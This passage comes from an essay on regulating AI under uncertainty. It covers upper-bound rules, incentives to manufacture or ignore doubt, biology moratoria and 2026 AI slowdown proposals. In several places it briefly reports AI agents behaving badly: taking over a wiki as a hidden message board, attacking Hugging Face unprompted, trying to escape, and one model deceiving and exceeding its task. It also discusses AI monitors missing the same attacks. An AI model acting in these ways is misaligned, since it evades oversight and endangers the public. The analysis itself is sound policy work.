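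Assuming independence is also the easiest way to get a low bound, because it requires no extra testing. Butler and Finelli's earlier paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), considers three versions of a program that vote on each decision. Each version fails once in a million runs, and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that the system fails in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

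Experiments have shown that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, because some problems are hard for everyone. AI monitors with similar training might also miss the same attacks. If three monitors each missed 1% of attacks, a developer who assumed they failed independently would calculate that one attack in a million gets past all three, but the true figure could be as high as 1%. A regulator can guard against this by asking for the bound both with and without the independence assumption. If the bound is below the limit only with the assumption, the developer still has to show that the monitors fail independently.

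### When it differs from the disqualification rule

The disqualification rule also requires a low enough upper bound, so the two positions give the same verdict if they use the same fixed limit. Neither would currently allow superintelligence, because nobody has a credible low upper bound on its risk.

The upper-bound rule differs from the disqualification rule when the limit depends on what people stand to gain. Suppose a government has good evidence that an AI system for designing vaccines has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. In an ordinary year, it might set the limit at 1 in 100,000 and reject the system. During a deadly pandemic, the benefits would be much larger, and a break-even calculation might raise the limit to 1 in 1,000. The system would then be tolerable, although the evidence about it had not changed. Under the disqualification rule, the pandemic could not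 affect the decision.

Upper bounds can also help when every option is dangerous. Suppose a government knew that the chance of catastrophe was at most 1 in 100 under a short pause and at most 1 in 10 under a long halt. The disqualification rule might reject both options for exceeding the government's limit, but the government could still prefer the pause because it has the lower upper bound. It could not make this comparison if the only bound it had for both options was a probability of 1.

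## How rules about uncertainty reward exaggerating or neglecting it

When a system's approval depends on an upper bound on its risk, people who want to stop the system gain from pushing that bound up. Under the disqualification rule, they may not even need a figure of their own if they can raise enough doubt about everyone else's that nobody can defend a bound. If officials can restrict only what they have proved dangerous, a developer gains from leaving the danger unmeasured.

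### How one study can decide the outcome

Suppose a government tolerates an AI system if its chance of causing a catastrophe is below 0.1%. Researchers broadly agree that the chance for one system is at most 0.05%, so it passes. A new study then puts the top of the range at 5%. Reviewers think little of the study and give it a weight of 1%. Using the highest figure from each side, the weighted average is

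(0.99 × 0.05%) + (0.01 × 5%) = 0.0995%

which is still just under the limit. But a rule that looks only at the top of the range takes no account of the weights. The top is now 5%, fifty times the limit, so the rule forbids the system.

Ten more studies confirming the old range would not change that result. Whoever produces the highest estimate therefore has a veto, which makes such an estimate worth paying for. Opponents of the system don't need anyone to lie, because if twenty honest teams study the same question with imprecise methods, the highest of their answers will probably be too high. The opponents only have to publicise it.

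Averaging weakens this incentive but does not remove it. If the study's estimate had been 6% instead of 5%, the average would have been about 0.11%, which is over the limit. A bound at a stated confidence is harder to manipulate. Since 99% of the weight is on figures of 0.05% or less, the 95% upper bound stays at 0.05% no matter how high the dissenters' estimate is. But it would also stay there if the dissenters had found a real danger, and a 99.9% bound would again depend on their study.

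A defender of the disqualification rule can correctly reply that a poor study does not make a good bound any less credible. But somebody has to decide which studies are poor, and the developer has as much reason to get a study dismissed as its opponents have to get it counted.

### Beef hormones and modified crops

Trade officials have long faced a version of this problem, since a country that wants to protect its farmers can exaggerate doubts about the safety of foreign food. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, members must base import restrictions made on these grounds on a risk assessment. If the scientific evidence is insufficient, a member may restrict imports provisionally, but it must seek better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

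The European Community banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban in 1996. Europe defended it partly by appealing to the precautionary principle. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the principle did not override the duty to assess the risk, and that Europe had no assessment that supported the ban.

One expert in the case, George Lucier, estimated that about one woman in every million would get breast cancer from eating beef from cattle treated with oestrogens. The Appellate Body decided that this single opinion could not outweigh the studies that had found the meat safe, because Lucier had not based it on his own research into hormone residues in meat. But the Appellate Body also held that governments may act on a minority view from "qualified and respected sources".

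In 2006, a WTO panel decided a similar case about genetically modified crops. It found that Europe had unduly delayed approvals between 1999 and 2003, and that six European countries had banned particular products without an adequate risk assessment. Those countries could not call the evidence insufficient, because the European Union's own scientific committees had already assessed the products.

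Neither ruling proves that Europe exaggerated a danger for gain. The panel that first heard the beef case inferred that Europe's real aim was to keep out North American meat, but the Appellate Body rejected this inference and accepted that Europeans were sincerely worried about hormones. The panel in the crops case did not decide whether the crops were safe. Requiring evidence also had a limited effect, since Europe kept the beef ban even though the United States retaliated with tariffs on $116.8 million of European exports a year.

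### Tobacco and benzene

The best-documented campaign to exaggerate uncertainty had the opposite aim, to prevent regulation. David Michaels described it in *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008), and Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). In December 1953, the heads of the main American cigarette companies met to plan a response to research linking smoking with cancer. They hired a public relations firm and set up a research committee, which stressed how much scientists still did not know. Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, summed up the strategy in a 1969 internal memo: "Doubt is our product". Oreskes and Conway found that a few of the scientists who helped the industry later cast doubt on the evidence for acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming.

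Doubt helped cigarette companies because officials were unlikely to act without strong evidence of harm. Under a rule that banned whatever nobody could show to be safe, the same doubt would have been a reason to ban cigarettes. The tobacco case is therefore good evidence that people will manufacture uncertainty when a rule rewards them for it, but it is not evidence that opponents of a technology have done so. Few campaign groups have as much money as a tobacco company, though a technology's commercial rivals might.

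American regulators learned how much the burden of proof matters when they tried to protect workers from benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The agency knew of no safe level, so it chose the lowest limit it thought industry could achieve, without estimating how many lives it would save. The oil industry sued. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit because the agency had not shown that workers faced a significant risk under the old one. The main opinion suggested that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death might well be significant and that a one in a billion chance clearly was not. In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that the ruling made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty.

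The agency brought back the same limit in 1987, this time estimating that 45 years of exposure at the old limit would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths for every 1,000 workers. This was almost a hundred times the level the Court had suggested might be significant. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that the nine-year delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths. The Court had said that the agency could use cautious assumptions and had not demanded certainty, but employers still had little reason to help the agency produce an estimate that would cost them money.

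### The reward for not knowing

The burden of proof affects a developer's incentive to test. Suppose a company would earn 100 from releasing an AI system, and a free test has a 10% chance of revealing a danger serious enough to stop the release.

| | Expected earnings without the test | Expected earnings with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Officials must prove danger | 100 | 90 |
| The developer must show safety | 0 | 90 |

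If officials have to prove danger, a safety test can only cost the company money, whereas a company that has to show safety cannot earn anything without one. Companies also test for other reasons, such as avoiding lawsuits or protecting their reputations, but they can still decide how much of the results to publish.

Anthropic's account of how much AI is speeding up its research is a recent case of partial disclosure. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is roughly the highest threshold in its safety policy. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above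 two.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated from one of its leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it judged that the public version understated the acceleration and that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

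METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared the same day. METR staff had spent eleven weeks interviewing Anthropic employees and studying internal data, and most concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Readers cannot properly check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the confidential details could help its competitors speed up their own work.

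That reason is plausible. A rival could use details of how Anthropic speeds up its research, and a faster race might increase the risk METR was assessing. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and outsiders could not tell the difference. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic could protect its secrets from rivals and still show the evidence to public officials. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, wrote on behalf of a House of Commons committee on 4 December to request a confidential copy of the unredacted assessment within a week. Anthropic had declined to give it to the committee on the grounds that public disclosure could help other developers. Byrne added that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI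 developers put competition before public safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

There is also evidence against a cynical reading. Anthropic measured the acceleration, invited METR in and gave it more access than it had expected. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with voluntarily disclosing alarming information in August. Anthropic also declared that it had met the threshold five days after METR's reviews. But meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop work, so it had less to gain from a low figure than a company facing a legal ban would have.

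Some of the problem was weak measurement rather than secrecy. Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, concluded that the risk from automated research was very low. According to METR (2026), that conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Anthropic's models were by then scoring near the maximum on most of the relevant tests. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the sample was so small and people find such survey questions hard to answer accurately.

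OpenAI may have kept quiet for longer about an incident in which its agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on their tasks. The incident came to light in September, and the technology site Techdirt reported that OpenAI seemed to have known about it for months.

### Whether AI companies gain from talk of danger

Critics also accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger. Companies can advertise how powerful their products are by warning about them, and strict rules may cost small competitors more than large ones. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for regulation that would give them control of the industry.

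The accusation returned in September 2026, when those three companies' leaders and Elon Musk all supported slowing AI development. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, think the leaders may have selfish motives but that AI could still be as dangerous as they claim. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to look for other evidence, and some of it comes from people who aren't selling AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, told the BBC that a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody really knew how to estimate it.

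Warning that a product is dangerous can also hurt the company that makes it. Anthropic described its Mythos models as so good at finding security flaws that it at first let only selected organisations use them. Techdirt suggested that this was probably somewhere between marketing hype and appropriate caution. In June 2026 the Trump administration put export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company shut down access to both just after releasing them. A jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, prompted the controls, so it is unclear how much the company's own warnings contributed. But a company that only wanted publicity would not want the government to treat its product like a weapon.

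The charge that AI companies exaggerate risk is most plausible when their warnings concern AI in general. A company gains most if officials believe that advanced AI is dangerous but that its own systems are safe, because they might then restrict only its rivals. Its warnings about the technology and its reassurances about its own models could therefore both be self-serving. Outsiders can compare the warnings with independent research, but the company holds most of the evidence behind the reassurances.

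### Changing the incentives

One remedy is to have an outside group do the measuring. METR took no payment from Anthropic, kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could tell readers when a finding depended on redacted evidence. Yet it relied on the company's goodwill. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, and that METR acknowledged it might lose future access if it criticised redactions. Anthropic could also have vetoed an earlier review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although the company redacted nothing. Assessors with a legal right to the evidence would be in a stronger position.

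Making assessors independent doesn't help if nobody knows how to do the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that companies rarely make safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can develop such methods. Until those methods exist, an honest assessor may have to report that nobody can bound the risk.

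Requiring companies to produce evidence would at least stop them from benefiting when they fail to look for it. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes a similar exercise for the most severe AI risks. These estimates would give officials a figure for the losses, which is one of the two inputs to a break-even calculation, but not the probability of a disaster. If several companies had to price the same scenario, an unusually low estimate would stand out.

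To limit exaggeration by opponents, a regulator could set a minimum standard for the studies that count. The ruling on Lucier's estimate suggests testing whether the dissenters have studied the danger themselves. Credentials are not enough, since the tobacco industry easily found qualified scientists. A better test would require dissenters to publish their data and methods, and would hold low estimates to the same standard. It could still exclude a correct early warning, because the first people to notice a danger often have little data. A regulator could respond to a weak but plausible study by paying for a better one, without letting the weak study decide the outcome.

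Restrictions could also have an expiry date, as the WTO's provision for reviewing provisional measures implies. An expiry date gives officials a reason to look for evidence instead of relying indefinitely on its absence. But a developer that knows a ban will lapse in two years may withhold its own evidence until then. If the ban instead continues until somebody proves the system safe, the system's opponents gain from obstructing the research. One solution is to let a restriction lapse only if the developer has handed over the evidence the regulator asked for.

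The same reasoning applies to the default, which is what happens when evidence is missing. The burden of ignorance should fall on whoever can most easily reduce it. California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people about exposure to listed carcinogens unless they can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. This gave companies that had benefited from vague standards a reason to want precise ones, and the state has since set exposure levels for hundreds of chemicals. But warning signs are so cheap that many businesses put them up without measuring anything, so a default meant to encourage testing has to cost businesses more than the test would.

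AI developers can find out more easily than anyone else what their own models can do and how their agents have misbehaved. A regulator could therefore presume that a model had crossed a danger threshold until its developer showed otherwise. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to treat its models as over the threshold in August, because its private estimate was so close to two that the company could not have shown they were below it.

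Nobody can easily find out how likely a superintelligence would be to cause human extinction, so little new evidence would come from a default that made developers stop until they knew.

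## Research that scientists halted because its danger could not be measured

Biologists have stopped research several times because they could not measure its danger. These moratoria are the closest real precedents for the disqualification rule, and most of them ended before anyone had measured the risk.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. The biologist Robert Pollack warned Berg that the bacteria might escape and carry tumour genes into people, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had a simple way to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, so many laboratories could soon do similar work.

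In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, published the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories gave no probability of harm and wrote that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

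The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow. They still could not estimate the risk. In their summary statement they gave "this ignorance" as the reason for considerable caution, but they let most of the work resume, with stricter containment for experiments they suspected were more hazardous.

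The scientists had no probabilities, so they graded the experiments by plausible reasoning. Experiments with bacteria that already swap genes in nature needed the least containment. Experiments with DNA from mammals needed more than those with DNA from cold-blooded animals, because mammal DNA was more likely to carry viruses that could infect people. For the riskier experiments, scientists had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from very dangerous pathogens, remained off limits. Using weakened bacteria made an epidemic less likely whatever its original probability, so scientists could reduce the risk without measuring it.

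The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into detailed rules in 1976. Better evidence came later. In 1979, for example, after the agency had begun to relax the rules, NIH researchers reported that mice did not become infected when they swallowed or were injected with bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. Watson soon decided that the fears he had endorsed were groundless, and Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that researchers had since done countless experiments without a reported incident. That record does not prove the halt was a mistake, because it did not exist in 1974.

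The halt did little to hinder research, but the rules that followed hindered it more. Those rules required the highest level of containment for copying the human insulin gene, so in 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert had to fly to a former germ-warfare laboratory at Porton Down in England to attempt the work. It failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. Boyer's company, Genentech, built the gene from chemicals instead. The rules were less strict for synthetic DNA, and Genentech made human insulin that year.

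### Influenza that spreads between mammals

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the bird flu virus H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. In nature, H5N1 rarely infects people and hardly ever spreads between them. But of the roughly 580 people with confirmed infections by January 2012, nearly 60% had died.

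A version of H5N1 bird flu that spread like seasonal flu might have killed an enormous number of people. Nobody knew how likely it was to escape from a lab or how deadly it would be. Doctors had probably missed many mild human cases, and the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air survived.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in work to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments review their safety rules. They may also have hoped to avoid stricter limits. The pause lasted a year and ended after the World Health Organization and several governments had issued guidance. American-funded laboratories had to wait a few weeks longer for new US government rules. The researchers argued that they had a responsibility to resume because H5N1 might evolve to spread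 between people on its own, and the research could help health services prepare. They did not claim that anyone had put an upper limit on the risk of an escape.

The US government imposed a longer halt in October 2014, after accidents in its own laboratories that summer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had potentially exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. The government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research, which here meant experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants for this work to stop voluntarily.

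Two months later the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby tried to calculate the danger. American high-containment laboratories had recorded about two accidental infections for every 1,000 laboratory-years. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that one infection with a transmissible flu virus would start a pandemic at between 5% and 60%. For one laboratory working for one year, that gives

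0.2% × 5% = 0.01%

0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%

They estimated that each year of work in one laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average. Fouchier replied in 2015 that they had not accounted for the extra precautions in his laboratory, and calculated that work there would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Even their lower estimate of how often a pandemic would start, once in 10,000 years, is more than three million times as high. Fouchier was right that an average for all laboratories might not apply to his. But his figure is far smaller than the chance that he made a mistake in his reasoning, which is the problem Ord and colleagues identified in the safety calculations for particle colliders.

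The government then paid a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, for an independent assessment. Its 2016 report, about 1,000 pages long, compared the risks of different experiments but did not give the absolute risk, because too little was known about how often laboratory workers make mistakes.

The government lifted the pause anyway, in December 2017. Under the new rules, a panel would review each proposal before the government funded it, to judge whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. The pause had stopped 21 projects, but NIH exempted ten of them before it ended, including some on MERS, a disease with no approved vaccine. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a stricter policy.

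### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, or can yet build even an ordinary bacterium from non-living parts.

*Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024 by 38 scientists led by the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, warned against trying to create bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. A technical report of about 300 pages set out the reasoning. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, and the enzymes that cut up foreign proteins might not work on mirror versions. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply in people, animals and plants without provoking a normal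 defence. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and most microbes that eat bacteria would have trouble digesting it, so it might also spread through soil and oceans.

Adamala and her colleagues gave no probability for any of this. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody create them unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The recommendation covers even mirror bacteria with built-in safeguards, which an accident or a later change to the organism could defeat. This is very close to the disqualification rule, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to go ahead. Adamala gave up her own work towards a mirror cell.

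One reason to doubt the warning is that mirror bacteria might not find enough to eat, since most sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness for them. According to the technical report, however, some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and scientists could engineer a mirror bacterium to digest ordinary sugars. Neither point shows that such a bacterium would thrive in the wild, but it could be dangerous without thriving everywhere.

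Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror life. Since then, the debate has mostly been about how far short of a living cell the research should stop. The Chinese biochemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, objected in *Nature* that mirror organisms were a distant prospect and that restrictions could hold back useful work on mirror molecules. These molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that cells use to make proteins. It would let chemists produce mirror proteins cheaply but also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell.

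### Whether ignorance was enough

| Halt | Who stopped | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists worldwide, voluntarily | 7 months | Containment graded by suspected hazard |
| Transmissible H5N1, 2012 | Flu researchers, voluntarily | 12 months | Guidance and new safety rules |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | The US government, by withholding funds | 38 months | Review of each proposal before funding |
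| Mirror life, 2024 | Scientists in the field, before anyone could build it | Continuing | Would require evidence of safety |

In every case, scientists could describe how the harm would come about. Berg's letter also discussed a third kind of experiment, joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. Its dangers were just as unmeasured, but because the signatories had a less specific idea of what could go wrong, they asked only that scientists weigh such experiments carefully. The H5N1 moratorium also did not cover research that would not make the virus spread more easily. If not knowing the probability had been reason enough to stop, scientists would have had to halt much more research. Physicists kept their colliders running because the proposed ways of destroying the Earth did not hold up when examined.

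Not knowing the size of the risk still influenced these decisions. If good evidence in 1974 had shown that the chance of an epidemic was one in a trillion, Berg and his colleagues would have had no reason to ask for a halt, and NIH relaxed its rules once the evidence became reassuring. The moratoria therefore fit the version of the disqualification rule that requires a realistic threat, but are poor precedents for a version that applies to any imaginable catastrophe.

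These cases also count against the rule's remedy. The first three halts ended with better precautions or oversight, but without a credible upper bound on the risk. The rule would have required scientists to continue the halt on recombinant DNA for years, and gain-of-function research might never have resumed. The moratorium on mirror life is the only one of the four that stops research indefinitely because evidence is missing. Its feared harm also comes closest to extinction, and scientists lose almost nothing today by giving up mirror bacteria.

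### The 2023 letter on pausing AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. The letter gave gain-of-function research as an example of dangerous work that society had already paused. It called for developers to build powerful AI systems only once people were confident that the risks would be manageable, and for that confidence to "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". This standard of proof rises with severity, and for the most dangerous systems it would come close to the disqualification rule.

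No leading company stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he complained that the letter calling for a pause lacked technical detail about where one was needed. Musk announced his own AI company that July.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because researchers could not have used the time well. AI models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them to make later systems safe would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

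This is a good argument about laboratory research, and it applies the earlier point that waiting has value only if people learn something while they wait. But the 2023 letter also asked developers to spend the six months agreeing on shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit, and asked governments to build up regulators. Neither task required better models. In September 2026, Amodei was still asking for outside evaluators and common safety standards.

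### What AI company leaders proposed in September 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune, they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development in case it became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement did not commit anyone to slowing down.

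The warnings became more urgent in early September, when Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and said that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

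In his essay of 12 September, Amodei worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that people might lose the ability to understand and control the results. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, and he feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Like the biologists, he could describe how the harm might happen but had no probability for it.

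His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the same kind of continuing access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
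3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. For the third, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei described several possible agreements. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as designing biological weapons, would be the easiest to reach. Getting rival countries to test their models before release would be harder, and agreeing on a "speed limit" for AI systems that can develop improved versions of themselves would be hardest. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent.

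None of this is a moratorium. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His company also asked for a national law. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of public policy wanted the government to test the most advanced models and have the power to block those "that prove to be unsafe". This burden of proof differs from the disqualification rule's, because a model whose danger nobody could measure would pass.

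Altman agreed the same day that companies needed to pace frontier AI development, and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development, according to Berkowitz's follow-up article, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

On 23 September, Amodei and Altman asked the UN Security Council for international safeguards, but governments were less willing to act. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to put AI at the centre of the G20's discussions the following year. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global governance.

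Six days later, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. The accord adopted something like the first step of Amodei's plan but left out the slowdown.

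By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still rejected a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He also objected to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. The Asilomar scientists took much the same view when they let work resume with weakened bacteria. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI's agents tried to escape, which those bacteria could not do.

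### Why biologists found it easier to stop

The biologists found it easier to stop because only a few laboratories could do the work, but only a few companies build the most advanced AI, so this does not explain why those companies have not stopped too. The biologists risked losing a discovery to a rival, whereas American officials think their country could lose its security if it paused AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem among companies, each of which would lose ground to its rivals if it slowed down alone. Amodei argues that going from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress would give up little strategic advantage. That may be true of a small slowdown, but a small slowdown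 would also add less time for safety research.

The biologists also had less money at stake. In 1974 most of them worked at universities or public institutes, and the products of genetic engineering were years away. Berg warned in 2008 that an agreement like Asilomar would come too late once company scientists dominated a field. Company scientists already dominate AI. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could exceed $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The government could stop gain-of-function research by withholding grants, but AI companies do not depend on them.

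Biologists who halted their research could usually do other work that was nearly as useful. Chemists can make mirror-image drugs without a mirror cell, and flu researchers could track the viruses already circulating in birds. AI companies could likewise keep selling their existing models while studying and improving the models' safety. That option makes a slowdown more practical than it was in 2023, but customers and investors may still prefer whichever company has the newest model.

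A moratorium is easier to follow and to check when the line between permitted and forbidden work is clear. The line for mirror life is fairly clear because a cell made of mirror molecules either grows and divides or doesn't. The 2023 letter's limit, "more powerful than GPT-4", was vaguer because a model can be better than GPT-4 at some tasks and worse at others. A speed limit on AI research is even harder to define. METR had Anthropic's internal data and could still estimate only roughly how much the company's progress had sped up. Biologists also disagree about their own line as research gets closer to it, as the dispute over mirror ribosomes shows.

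### The model that failed its tests

On 28 September 2026, sixteen days after Altman had backed a slowdown, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI had measured the problem, unlike scientists who halted research because they could not measure its danger. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what people had asked of it without checking back for instructions. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

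The decision meant giving up a product launch, and it is good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a model that does badly in tests. But OpenAI could make it without estimating the chance of a catastrophe or worrying that the chance could not be estimated. If GPT-6.1 Astra had done well on both evaluations, OpenAI would probably have released it in October, even if its chance of causing a catastrophe was still unknown. OpenAI's partial pause in August was closer to the disqualification rule, because it began when the company could not rule out a dangerous capability.
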